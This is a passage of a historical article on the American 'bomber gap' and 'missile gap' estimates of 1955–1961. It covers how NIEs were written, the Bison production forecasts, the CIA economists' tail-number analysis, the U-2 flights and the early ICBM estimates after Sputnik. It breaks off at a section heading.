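# The bomber gap and the missile gap: how American estimates of Soviet forces overshot, 1955–1961

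## Soviet weapons and American estimators before 1955

The bomber gap and the missile gap were mistaken American beliefs about Soviet nuclear forces. From about 1955 to 1958, many American officials thought the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range jet bombers. From about 1957 to 1961, many thought it had, or would soon have, a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. American intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of each weapon. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 of the jet bomber that had caused the alarm, and it had only a handful of ICBMs ready to fire in 1961, when satellite photographs settled the missile question.

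Trained analysts argued over the official forecasts for months, and the heads of the intelligence agencies reviewed them before they went to the president. It is hard to understand how this process went so far wrong twice in six years without knowing what the analysts feared and how little of the Soviet Union they could see.

### Why long-range weapons mattered

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had atomic bombs but hardly any means of dropping them on the United States. Its Tu-4 bomber was a copy of the American B-29 of the Second World War, and a jet successor, the Tu-16, entered service only in 1954. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a historical commentary on the estimates of the period, either aircraft could just reach North America on a one-way mission. But in an October 1949 paper collected in Burr (2009), US Air Force Intelligence judged that the Tu-4 could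 fly two-way missions against the north-western United States. Even at the end of 1951, Burr notes, the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs that it could deliver.

A heavy bomber with true intercontinental range would change this, and an ICBM would change it more. Bombers needed hours to cross the Arctic, and fighters could shoot some of them down, but a missile would arrive in about half an hour and nothing could stop it after launch.

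In the 1950s, American strategy relied on the threat of retaliation by Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's nuclear bombers. SAC had far more bombers than the Soviet Union, but they were parked on a small number of airfields with no protection against nuclear blast. An attacker who caught them on the ground might destroy most of the force with a few weapons for each base. A Soviet force large enough to attack all the airfields would therefore be frightening even if it was smaller than SAC's. In March 1956, the agencies listed the destruction of American nuclear forces as the first Soviet aim at the start of a war, and they assumed that the Soviet Union would attack with as little warning as possible.

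### How the agencies wrote an estimate

The American intelligence agencies issued their formal joint forecasts as National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). The system dates from 1950, and Steury (1996), a CIA historian, describes how it worked. The CIA housed a Board of National Estimates, made up of roughly ten to fifteen senior people, many of them academics. Its first chairman was a Harvard historian, William Langer, and its second a Yale historian, Sherman Kent. The Board sent out a list of questions, and each agency wrote a contribution on the matters it knew. The Board and its staff used these to write a draft. Representatives of the agencies, typically majors, colonels and naval commanders on the military side, then went through it in a series of meetings, arguing over the wording. The result went to a committee of the agency heads, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence.

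The estimate belonged to the director. A majority of the agency heads could not overrule him, but he could not force them to agree either. An agency that lost the argument could record its dissent in a footnote, usually in the name of its chief, with a formula such as "The Assistant Chief of Staff, Intelligence, USAF, believes". Steury treats these footnotes as part of the community's judgment, because they showed policymakers the range of opinion. They also meant that the Board did not have to write platitudes that everyone could sign. But the main text gave the Board's view, so agencies that disagreed appeared as dissenters, even though, as Steury points out, all the agencies had much the same information. They disagreed mostly about how to interpret it.

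The wording of estimates could also be ambiguous. In March 1951 the Board described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". A poll of its members then showed that one meant odds of 80 to 20 in favour of an attack and another meant 20 to 80.

The CIA wrote the estimates, but it did not control the research on military subjects. In January 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, had divided intelligence work by "dominant interest". The Army got military intelligence, the Navy naval intelligence, the Air Force air intelligence and the State Department political intelligence. Only economics, science and technology were not assigned to a single agency. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a later history of its analysis of the Soviet Union, describes the State Department and the armed services as adamant that the CIA should not do political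 or military analysis. The agency could study what Soviet factories produced or what Soviet engineers could design, but for the size and organisation of Soviet forces it depended on the services, which were the main contributors to the military estimates until 1961.

Each service assessed the Soviet forces it competed with. An Air Force officer who counted Soviet bombers worked for an organisation that was asking Congress for bombers, and from 1956 the agencies planned to finish the yearly estimates on Soviet forces in November or December, in time for the defence budget. The Army and the Navy had some reason to favour lower estimates of Soviet bombers, since more money for the Air Force meant less for them. Budgets were not the only possible reason for high estimates. The services had the fullest files and the most experienced staffs, and officers who had spent their careers in bombers could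 sincerely expect another great power to want many of them. But the Board had few independent means of checking what Air Force Intelligence told it about Soviet aircraft.

### What analysts could see

Stalin had restored strict secrecy after the war, and the restrictions remained after his death. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's study of the missile gap, published by the CIA, describes how most of the country was closed to Westerners and how Soviet citizens who talked to them risked the attention of the secret police. For most of the 1950s, Western intelligence services had no long-term agent with access to the Soviet missile programme.

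The attachés at the Moscow embassies could watch what the Soviet armed forces chose to show. The main occasions were the May Day parade and the summer air displays, where a careful observer could photograph and count new aircraft as they flew past in daylight. Soviet officials knew the attachés were watching and arranged the displays to hide about as much as they revealed.

Soviet missiles, unlike aircraft, were not displayed in flight over Red Square, and the best early sources on them were Germans. At the end of the war the Soviet Union had taken some 400 German missile scientists and technicians, along with captured equipment. Western interrogators questioned them as they came home, as well as émigrés and the occasional defector. These people could explain how the programme had begun but knew little about its current work, because the Soviet engineers had gone on without them. Their fragmentary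 information did lead analysts to Kapustin Yar, a missile test range north of the Caspian Sea. In 1953 the British sent a Canberra reconnaissance aircraft to photograph the range, and Soviet fighters damaged it and nearly shot it down.

It was safer to watch the Kapustin Yar test range from outside the Soviet Union. The US Air Force built a large radar at Diyarbakir in south-eastern Turkey, which from 1955 could track missiles launched from the range. Other stations listened for the radio signals that carried data on a test missile's performance. These methods were good at showing that a missile had flown and how far, but they could not show whether a factory was producing it in quantity or whether troops were building launch sites for it somewhere in a country of 22 million square kilometres.

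Analysts could therefore learn fairly early that a new weapon existed, but almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union had or meant to build. In the foreword to NIE 11-56, the March 1956 estimate of Soviet ability to attack the United States, they called their evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary". They said that forecasting Soviet forces three years ahead meant relying partly on their own judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

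### The bomb of 1949 and other early arrivals

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces three years of American forecasts of the event. In October 1946 analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which went to President Truman that July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even remotely possible and mid-1953 as the most probable. The intelligence staffs of the State Department and all three services concurred. The CIA's analysts repeated these dates five days before the test and, according to Burr, again on 20 September, more than two weeks after an American weather plane had picked up the radioactive debris. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter,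 told Congress that the error was only a few months, but the test came about ten months before his analysts' earliest date and nearly four years before their most probable one. British intelligence came closer, expecting a bomb by January 1951.

The analysts had concluded that the Soviet programme must be slow because prewar geological surveys showed little good uranium ore in the country. Meanwhile, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the East, at a time when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they set the finding aside because the known ore could not supply them. Steury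 writes that Soviet miners were in fact already working usable deposits in the Urals. The same 1947 report included a worst case in which Soviet scientists moved as fast as the Americans had during the war and could have a bomb by January 1950. That date was about four months after the actual first test, much closer than the analysts' best guess of mid-1953. Air Force Intelligence had also endorsed the mid-1953 date, which is evidence against the view that the services always exaggerated.

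Other Soviet weapons also came early. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, used a much less powerful design than the first American one, but it came only about nine months later, and its timing was another shock in Washington, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Bison, a jet heavy bomber, appeared over Moscow in 1954 and in worrying numbers in 1955, and the first ICBM test and Sputnik followed in 1957. But not every estimate made before 1955 was too low. In NIE 11-5-54 the agencies projected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. They expected Soviet designers to move in stages from the Tu-4 through something like the huge American B-36 to a modern jet, with mass production only at the end of the decade. The designers skipped the middle stage, but the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, so the projection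 was about right, though a little high, and much more accurate than those that replaced it after 1955. Judging whether the surprises pushed the later estimates up requires the whole history of both gaps.

### What a state can do and what it will do

Much of the later confusion came from mixing two kinds of forecast. A capability estimate is what the Soviet Union could build if it chose to, while a probable-programme estimate is what analysts thought it was likely to build. Suppose a Soviet factory has the space and workers to finish ten heavy bombers a month. The capability estimate for four years is then 480. If Soviet leaders want only about 100 before moving the money to missiles, the probable-programme estimate is about 100. Both estimates can be correct, but anyone who mistakes the first for the second will expect about 380 bombers too many.

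The habit of thinking in capabilities came from the armed forces. Abbot Smith, in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an essay for his fellow estimators at the CIA, explained that strict military doctrine did not let an intelligence officer leave out an enemy option because it was unlikely. Some soldiers held that even the commander should not guess, but should prepare for everything the enemy could do. This is sensible in a battle, where the options are few and a wrong guess may be fatal. Smith thought it could not work for a whole country. Britain could conquer Iceland, he pointed out, but nobody at the CIA needed to write about it, because doing so would serve no British purpose. National estimates had to leave out most of what a state could do, based on what it was likely to want. He also warned that policymakers should see a few reasonable alternatives, with the arguments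 for each, and not only the one the analysts believed in.

Smith also distinguished a force's gross capability, which is what it could do unopposed, from its net capability, which allows for the other side's resistance. The military authorities did not want intelligence officers to judge how American forces would fare in a war, so the yearly estimate of the Soviet air threat was a gross one. It gave the number of bombers the Soviet Union could send, without subtracting those American fighters would shoot down.

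Caution had the same effect. In July 1949 a State Department official explained in a covering note to the latest atomic estimate that military planners, who put a premium on being safe, assumed the Soviet Union would solve its remaining technical problems fairly quickly. That rule is defensible for planning, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. But it produces poor forecasts if readers mistake the cautious figure for the expected one.

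The estimators did not always distinguish clearly between the forces the USSR could build and those it would probably build. NIE 11-56 described Soviet forces that the USSR "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire by 1959". In the same sentence, the estimators added that they could not say with confidence that the USSR would have them. They used a single set of numbers for both the capability and the probable programme, and most of the aircraft it included did not yet exist.

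## 1955–1958: the rise and fall of the bomber estimate

NIE 11-5-54 forecast about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, but American intelligence agencies had dropped that forecast by the end of the summer of 1955. By March 1956 they expected 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959, counting turboprops as well as jets, and by January 1957 they expected 800 by mid-1960. In June 1958 they cut the figure for 1960 to between 100 and 200. Throughout this period, Soviet factories were building only a few heavy bombers a month.

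### The displays over Moscow

Two Soviet bombers caused the alarm. The Bison had four jet engines and seemed close in performance to the American B-52, which was just entering service. The Bear, which had four turboprop engines (turbines that drive propellers), was slower than the Bison but could fly farther.

Westerners first saw a Bison at the May Day parade of 1954. A year later, American air attachés watched rehearsals for the next parade and reported at least twelve Bisons in the air, perhaps twenty. Air Force Intelligence reasoned that if the Soviet Union could fly that many at once, it had probably built 25 to 40. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter of *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) reprinted by Bird and Bird, dates this rehearsal to April 1954. The CIA's historians say that Bisons first appeared in significant numbers around May Day 1955. Their date is easier to believe because, by their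 account, the Soviet Union had made very few by then.

The Aviation Day display of July 1955 was the bigger shock. In Kaplan's account, the attachés counted 28 Bisons, in one formation of ten and two of nine. Three Bears flew in public for the first time that month, and Western observers concluded that both types were in series production.

Many later accounts say that the attachés counted the same aircraft more than once. According to the CIA's historians, about ten Bisons circled back and passed the reviewing stand again in different formations, so observers thought there were at least 20. Those ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. Kaplan writes more cautiously that some analysts began to suggest a repeat flight years afterwards, and that the theory "has never been confirmed".

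Production figures give the repeat-flight story some support. By April 1958 the agencies believed that the Soviet Union had built about 85 Bisons. If 28 already existed in July 1955, the factory made only 57 in the next 33 months, or 1.7 a month. If ten existed, it made 75, or 2.3 a month. Army Intelligence put output in late 1956 at two to three a month and thought it had been steady for some time, which fits a starting count of ten much better than one of 28. The comparison is not proof, because output was uneven and the figure of 85 was itself an estimate. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* re-examined the evidence for five important estimates, with heavy bombers listed first, to consider whether American analysts had been fooled.

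But the display alone cannot explain the forecast, because even 28 real bombers are far fewer than 700. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts used the attachés' reports mainly to confirm a calculation they were already making about a factory.

### From floor space to hundreds of bombers

The factory at Fili, in Moscow, built all the Bisons. No American could go inside, but the attachés could hear new bombers taking off and often see them. The aircraft flew to a military airfield nearby and never came back, so observers had no landings to mistake for departures. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War, and the attachés reported any new buildings.

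Kaplan describes how analysts built the forecast from this material. They began with the number of aircraft the attachés had seen and doubled it, because an air force can never fly all its aircraft on one day. From this estimate of the bombers already built, they roughly inferred how fast the factory was working. They then estimated how many bombers a plant with that much floor space could assemble if it used the space efficiently, assuming two shifts a day. They also assumed that the workers would get faster with practice, and that the Soviet Union would open a second Bison plant within a couple of years, once Fili had reached its best rate.

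American aircraft companies had a rule for the effect of practice, which they called the learning curve. In its usual form, the labour needed to build one aircraft falls by a fixed proportion each time total output doubles. If each doubling cuts the labour by 20%, the second aircraft takes 80% as much labour as the first, the fourth takes 64%, the eighth takes 51%, and the 64th, after six doublings, takes 26% (0.8 to the sixth power). If the first aircraft takes *L* hours, the *n*th takes about *L* × *n*^(−0.32). At the 64th aircraft, a workforce of constant size can build almost four aircraft in the time that the first one took.

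The effects of these assumptions multiply. If a hypothetical plant builds one bomber a month with a single shift, the learning curve raises output to almost four, a second shift to almost eight and a second plant to about fifteen. That is close to the rate the agencies' forecast required. NIE 11-56 forecast that the Soviet Union would have produced about 700 Bisons by mid-1959. With some 40 in service at the start of 1956, that meant building nearly 16 a month for three and a half years. The agencies later estimated that Fili's peak rate was three or four a month.

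Each step was a reasonable estimate of what a well-run factory could do. But the learning curve applies only when a factory keeps building the same aircraft, and Soviet engineers kept modifying the Bison until about the middle of 1956. The analysts also had no direct evidence that the Soviet government wanted Fili to work at full capacity, let alone that it planned a second plant. They had to assume these intentions to turn an estimate of what the Soviets could build into a forecast of what they probably would build.

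Analysts reasoned from what the Soviet Union would need. American targeting studies showed that an attacker would want about 500 intercontinental bombers to destroy the bases, cities and industries that analysts believed were Soviet targets. Kaplan considers this assumption about Soviet needs the most important one, because analysts accepted evidence that agreed with it and discounted evidence that did not. NIE 11-56 calculated that the Soviet Union could launch about 630 of its 700 heavy bombers from their home bases in 1959, and that about 500 would reach their targets. These figures are consistent with Kaplan's view, but it is not clear whether anyone worked backwards from 500.

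NIE 11-56, which the CIA later published with its historians' commentary, shows a second reason for the large number. The agencies admitted that they lacked the evidence to estimate the planned size of the Soviet bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They saw no sign that the Soviet Union was disbanding bomber units, so they assumed that the units would continue and receive new aircraft. In January 1956 they credited those units with 760 old piston-engined Tu-4s, 310 Tu-16 jet medium bombers (which NATO called the Badger), about 40 Bisons and about 35 Bears. They expected all the Tu-4s to be gone by mid-1959 and filled their places with 390 more Badgers, 360 more Bisons and 265 more Bears.

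The estimators also listed ways in which they might be wrong. Soviet leaders might change the size of the force or the balance between types of bomber, they wrote, or might decide to concentrate on missiles, which is roughly what happened. But the estimators thought that a Soviet ICBM would probably not be available before 1960 or 1961 and that the Soviet Union would have to rely on aircraft until then, and they based their figures on that assumption.

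### Congress and the B-52

In the spring and summer of 1956, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on American airpower, chaired by Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. General Curtis LeMay, the head of SAC, warned the senators that under existing plans the Soviet Union would overtake his force in striking power by about the end of the decade. According to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, the Air Force stirred up the subcommittee and the country with reports that the Soviets were building Bisons and Bears faster than Boeing was building B-52s.

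Later figures do not support this. Boeing was making about six B-52s a month when the alarm began. The Soviet Union was making two or three Bisons a month and, on average, no more than about two Bears, so its combined output was probably lower than Boeing's. But the difference was small, and anyone who believed Soviet output was about to rise to 15 or 20 a month had good reason to worry.

The administration had already begun to respond shortly before the hearings, when Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson raised the target for B-52 production from 17 a month to 20. Congress then gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. Production had still not reached 20 a month when Wilson lowered the target to 15 in 1957. He said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. Time reported that he also wanted to limit how many of the old model the Air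 Force would have, because Boeing was testing an improved B-52.

### Batches of five

Economists at the CIA made the strongest challenge to the Air Force's arithmetic. The agency had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but one of its divisions, under a young analyst named Edward Proctor, estimated how much the Soviet Union spent on them. To estimate the cost of the bomber programme, Proctor's staff needed to know how many bombers there were, which gave them a reason to ask for all the data on Fili. They were soon studying the bomber force in detail, although that subject formally belonged to the Air Force.

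According to Kaplan, the economists knew from their work on civilian industries how Soviet factories marked their goods and how a serial number could reveal the month and year of manufacture. Bombers carried similar information on their tails, and it was legible in some of the photographs that the attachés took with long lenses outside Fili.

Air Force analysts believed that Fili built Bisons in batches of ten, which fit their figures for floor space, shifts and learning. The economists found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that each batch contained five aircraft and that the factory started numbering each new batch at the next multiple of ten.

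The strength of this evidence depends on how many aircraft they saw. If the batches really contained ten aircraft, and a photograph was equally likely to show any of them, each sighting had an even chance of showing a number that ended in 0 to 4. The chance that ten independent sightings would all show such a number is about 1 in 1,000. With only four sightings it is 1 in 16, which is weak evidence for overturning a national estimate. Several photographs of the same bomber would count as only one sighting.

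Air Force officers objected that the sample was too small to establish batches of five, especially when so much other information pointed to ten. The objection seemed fair because the economists could read the numbers in only a few of the many photographs, though the Air Force's budget might also have gained from a large Soviet fleet.

But they also had a second set of markings, which showed when each aircraft was made, and the small sample weakened this evidence much less. About as much time had passed between the bombers numbered 22 and 24 as between those numbered 24 and 31. If the batches contained five aircraft, number 30 came directly after 24, so the factory built two aircraft in each interval. If they contained ten, it built two in the first interval and seven in the second, which is hard to believe if production was even roughly steady.

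The Air Force's other evidence was also weaker than it seemed. Its officers had based their estimate of ten bombers to a batch partly on the plant's floor space and on what everyone believed about Soviet intentions, so they proved little by pointing out that it agreed with both. The July 1955 fly-past was the only independent observation on their side. The economists could only answer that it had been a fluke, or that the Soviet Union had flown every Bison it had.

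Batches of five alone would have cut the production estimate by about half. They also implied that the factory was not working at full capacity, so there was no reason to assume two shifts or a second plant. According to Kaplan, Proctor's staff and several analysts who worked for the Board of National Estimates were convinced by 1957 that the official estimate was wrong. Army Intelligence sided with them. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, hesitated because nearly all his information on Soviet bombers came from the Air Force, and the people disputing it had never studied aircraft before. If they were right, he would also have to explain why the CIA had endorsed the higher figures for so long.

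### What the U-2 photographs changed

While the analysts argued over tail numbers, the CIA began to photograph Soviet airfields with the U-2, a spy plane that could fly higher than any Soviet fighter. Eisenhower had allowed ten days of flights, and Bisons were among the main targets. The first flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, covered Leningrad and several large military airfields to count any Bisons on them. The next day, a second flight passed Moscow and photographed the Fili factory and Ramenskoye, where test pilots flew the new bombers. Three more flights followed before a Soviet protest arrived on 10 July and Eisenhower stopped the programme.

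Historians and popular accounts disagree about how these flights affected the bomber estimate. *The End of the Bomber Gap*, a passage from the CIA's own history of the U-2, presents the photographs as decisive. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. The July flights covered nine long-range bomber bases, and the photo-interpreters, who worked on the film until the end of August, found no Bisons at any of them. Dulles later spoke of "million-dollar" photography. The White House relied on the pictures when it refused Air Force requests for more B-52s.

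In another account, aerial photography instead inflated the estimate. According to this version, the pilot Martin Knutson photographed 30 Bisons, almost every one in the country, on a single airfield on 9 July 1956. Analysts then greatly overestimated the fleet because they assumed that other Soviet bomber bases held similar numbers.

The second story does not fit the records. The two flights of 9 July covered Eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia, but in most versions of the story the airfield is near Leningrad or at Engels on the Volga. Knutson may have photographed a row of Bisons somewhere, perhaps at a test or delivery airfield, but nobody seems to have extrapolated a larger fleet from them. The agencies estimated that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons in January 1956 and 40 in October, three months after the flights.

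The CIA's account describes the photographs correctly but overstates their effect. In January 1957, half a year after the flights, the agencies issued SNIE 11-6-57, a Special NIE on the Soviet ability to attack the United States. Its main sections, which the CIA has published, show that the bomber gap had not ended, because the agencies still expected 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960.

There are several likely reasons why the photographs changed the estimate so little. They covered nine bases, but the agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 27. The joint estimate had never put 100 Bisons in service, so the empty airfields refuted an Air Force claim without contradicting the agreed figure of 40. And no photograph taken in 1956 could show how many bombers Fili would build by 1960. That November, the CIA's *Reconnaissance* (1956) still described "large gaps" in U.S. knowledge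 of the Soviet ability to launch a nuclear attack. The director's office wrote it to argue for more reconnaissance, so it had a motive to stress the gaps, but they were real.

Secrecy also limited the use of the photographs. The CIA's Office of Security tied access to a person's job, so people lost it when they changed jobs, and it kept the information out of CIA publications. According to the CIA's history, many analysts who needed the pictures never saw them. In November 1956 the agency began to give out new figures for Bison production that drew on the photographs, but it could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money, while others suspected that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money.

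### The forecast comes down

Army Intelligence set out the main objection to the forecast of 500 Bisons by mid-1960 in a footnote to SNIE 11-6-57. The Soviet Union had 40 and would have to add more than ten a month, but the evidence showed production of two or three a month. Factories that were making other aircraft would have to switch to Bisons soon, and all of them would have to work at or near their best rate. The Army did not rule this out, but it thought a realistic figure would be lower. It wanted the estimate to give a range from 180, which was about what the current production rate would yield, to 500.

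According to the CIA's text of the estimate, the majority had several reasons for staying at 500. The number of Soviet long-range bomber regiments had apparently risen from 48 to 61 between January and October 1956. New aircraft were replacing the Tu-4, and there was good evidence that the Soviet Union was learning to refuel bombers in flight. The majority also argued that since the Soviet Union had developed the Bison and the Bear, it must intend to build up a heavy bomber force. The first three points were real evidence of expansion, but not much evidence about heavy bombers in particular, and the last repeated the assumption in question. The Army suspected that some of the new regiments were for tankers.

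By the spring of 1957 the Board of National Estimates also had doubts. Its memorandum of 16 May, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in Soviet units. The previous year's general estimate, NIE 11-4-56, had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of 1957. The Board wrote that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates" and that the forecast of about 800 heavy bombers for 1960 was now in question.

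The Board nevertheless decided against a correction. It noted that its count came from observed deliveries and was therefore a minimum, and it had some inconclusive evidence that Bison production was at last increasing. Its members expected to know more within a few months, and they did not like to publish one part of the estimate of Soviet forces separately from the rest. Instead they proposed to start work early on the bomber section of the next annual estimate, because the subject was "critical and contentious". These were ordinary reasons for delay, but as a result a forecast that the Board itself doubted stood for another six months.

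The agencies issued that next estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), or NIE 11-4-57, on 12 November 1957. They lowered the forecast for 1960 to between 400 and 600 heavy bombers, now including tankers. The Air Force held that the range should cover bombers alone, with tankers counted in addition. The Army and the Joint Staff considered the range too high, and the Navy preferred the bottom of it.

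The large bomber projections outlasted the launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957. In NIE 11-4-57, issued more than five weeks later, the agencies still expected several times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union had. The figures collapsed only in June 1958, in SNIE 11-7-58, a special estimate devoted to the Soviet bomber force. These dates do not quite support Kaplan's account that Sputnik ended the dispute and that the large projections then disappeared from the estimates.

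By then the evidence about production was much better. In the CIA's text of the estimate, the agencies reported that output at Fili had peaked at three or four Bisons a month in the summer of 1957 and then declined. They believed that production of the current model had virtually stopped after about 85 aircraft, and they were reasonably confident that no other factory was making it. The second plant had never existed. The Soviet Union had built 50 to 60 Bears at Kuibyshev, using only a fraction of one factory's capacity, and had probably stopped early in 1957. The existing Bisons had hardly flown in the previous six months.

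| Estimate | Heavy bombers forecast for 1959 | Heavy bombers forecast for 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | about 100 (jets only) | – |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 700 | – |
| NIE 11-4-56 (1956) | – | about 800 |
| SNIE 11-6-57 (January 1957) | – | 800 |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 250–450, with tankers | 400–600, with tankers |
| SNIE 11-7-58 (June 1958) | 100–150, with tankers | 100–200, with tankers |
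| Built by June 1959, according to Dulles | about 150–160 | – |

The last line of the table comes from Dulles's briefing to the National Security Council on 4 June 1959, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. He put total production at about 100 Bisons and 50 to 60 Bears. Most of the table gives bombers in service rather than total production, so the fairest comparison is with the production forecast in NIE 11-56. In that estimate, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to build about 1,160 heavy bombers by mid-1959, more than seven times as many as it did.

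The agencies came much closer on the total size of the Soviet long-range force. NIE 11-56 forecast 1,400 bombers of all types for mid-1959, and in April 1958 the agencies counted just over 1,450. They had correctly expected the units to continue but misjudged which aircraft would fill them. The Soviet Union kept many of its old Tu-4s and bought Badgers in large numbers. The agencies had expected these units to have 700 Badgers by 1959, but they had about 900 by the spring of 1958. Soviet factories had built between 1,800 and 1,900 Badgers by the time of Dulles's briefing, including those that went to other services.

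A Badger could reach the United States only on a one-way mission, but from its home base it could attack targets all over Europe and much of Asia. The Soviet aircraft industry had the capacity the analysts credited it with, but the government used much of it to build Badgers for targets nearer home. This is strong evidence against the assumption that Soviet planners would base their needs on the list of American targets.

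SNIE 11-7-58 was also a better forecast than its predecessors. The agencies said the Soviet Union could have 500 or 600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1963 if it wanted them, but gave 200 or 300 as the more likely number. For 1959 and 1960 they gave ranges and explained which Soviet decision would lead to each end. Even so, the likely figure for 1963 was probably too high. The CIA's historians count fewer than 100 Bisons and about 100 Bears in Soviet long-range aviation over the whole Cold War. Part of the error came from a new heavy bomber that the agencies expected to enter service around 1960. Air Force Intelligence went further and said in a footnote that it believed a Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft engine might already be in flight tests.

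John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the last two annual estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary. He found them generally consistent except on long-range bombers, where he saw "a continuing downward trend". The forecast for 1960 fell from 400–600 aircraft in NIE 11-4-57 to 100–200 in NIE 11-4-58, and the forecast for 1962 fell from 400–600 to 200–300.

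Nobody in Washington knew for certain why the Soviet Union had built so few bombers. In June 1959 Dulles told the National Security Council that the reasons were extremely difficult to state. SNIE 11-7-58 had offered two. Soviet planners were probably unhappy with the aircraft, since the Bison could not comfortably fly to most of the United States and back even if it refuelled on the way, and the Bear was slower and flew lower. They had probably also become confident that they would soon have an ICBM. Both explanations were plausible, and the second allowed analysts to go on believing that the Soviet Union wanted a large intercontinental force. On the same sheet that showed the shrinking bomber forecast, John Eisenhower noted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962. Kaplan thinks the estimators had in effect carried that number over from the bombers.

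## 1957–1959: Sputnik and the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles

In March 1956 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would probably not have an ICBM before 1960 or 1961. Howard Stoertz, who joined the staff of the Board of National Estimates that year, recalled a forecast of 1959 or 1960 in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (NIE 11-5-57, March 1957) called positive intelligence on the subject "minimal" in its foreword.

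Five months later the Soviet Union tested an ICBM. By the end of 1957 the agencies had moved their forecast for the first operational missiles from a date that was about right to an earlier one, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought that 500 missiles could follow within two or three years. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in mid-1960, according to Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose study Bird and Bird reprint.

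### Four launches from Tyura Tam

Around mid-1955 the Soviet Union began building a second missile test range. It ran some 3,500 nautical miles from Tyura Tam in Kazakhstan to Klyuchi on the Kamchatka peninsula, several times as far as the missiles at Kapustin Yar could fly. A U-2 photographed the launch site from a distance on 5 August 1957. On 26 August the Soviet news agency, TASS, announced a successful ICBM test, and two days later another U-2 flew directly over the site.

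American analysts had fragmentary evidence of launches on 21 August and 7 September and concluded that the Soviet Union had probably tested two ICBMs. Their only evidence of how far and how accurately the rockets could fly was Soviet statements and the length of the test range. They were inclined to believe TASS because earlier announcements of this kind had generally been true.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from Tyura Tam on 4 October and a much heavier satellite on 3 November. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, describe a psychological shock to the American public. Stoertz and his fellow analysts were less surprised because they had expected a Soviet satellite at about that time, but they were impressed that the same rocket served as both missile and satellite launcher. The United States had mostly kept its missile and satellite programmes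 apart, and Stoertz told WGBH that combining them made the Soviet effort look bigger and more vigorous than he had thought.

The agencies used the announced weights of the satellites to estimate the power of the rockets that launched them, in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (SNIE 11-10-57), a special estimate that they approved in two parts on 10 and 17 December 1957. To orbit the first satellite, which weighed 185 pounds, a rocket would need at least a first-stage engine with about 100 tons of thrust and a second-stage engine with 35 tons. As a missile, such a rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second satellite weighed 1,120 pounds and required either a third stage or a first stage about twice as powerful. A missile with the larger first stage could fly 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles, far enough to reach every important American target from well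 inside the Soviet Union. Most of the agencies thought the larger missile more likely, although they had no evidence that its engines existed. Army Intelligence expected the smaller one at first.

Both versions were too small. Parkinson and Potter give the thrust of the SS-6, the American name for the missile, as a million pounds, or about 450 metric tons. The analysts were right to be impressed by Soviet engines, but they did not realise that the rocket was so large that it would be awkward to move, house and fuel.

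The launches also did not show whether the missile could land within five nautical miles of its target, which the agencies wanted to know, because a satellite can miss its intended orbit by a margin that would be unacceptable in a weapon. The agencies did not know what kind of nose cone would protect the warhead as it fell back through the atmosphere, but assumed from American experience that this would cause no delay. Two of the four rockets had certainly carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief argued that the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches, so the real ICBM tests had not yet begun. The majority replied that early firings would mainly test the engines and the separation of the stages, so it hardly mattered what the rocket carried. That made sense as engineering, but it did not account for how many rockets the Soviet Union had, since each one used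 to launch a satellite left one fewer for testing the weapon.

### Where the number came from

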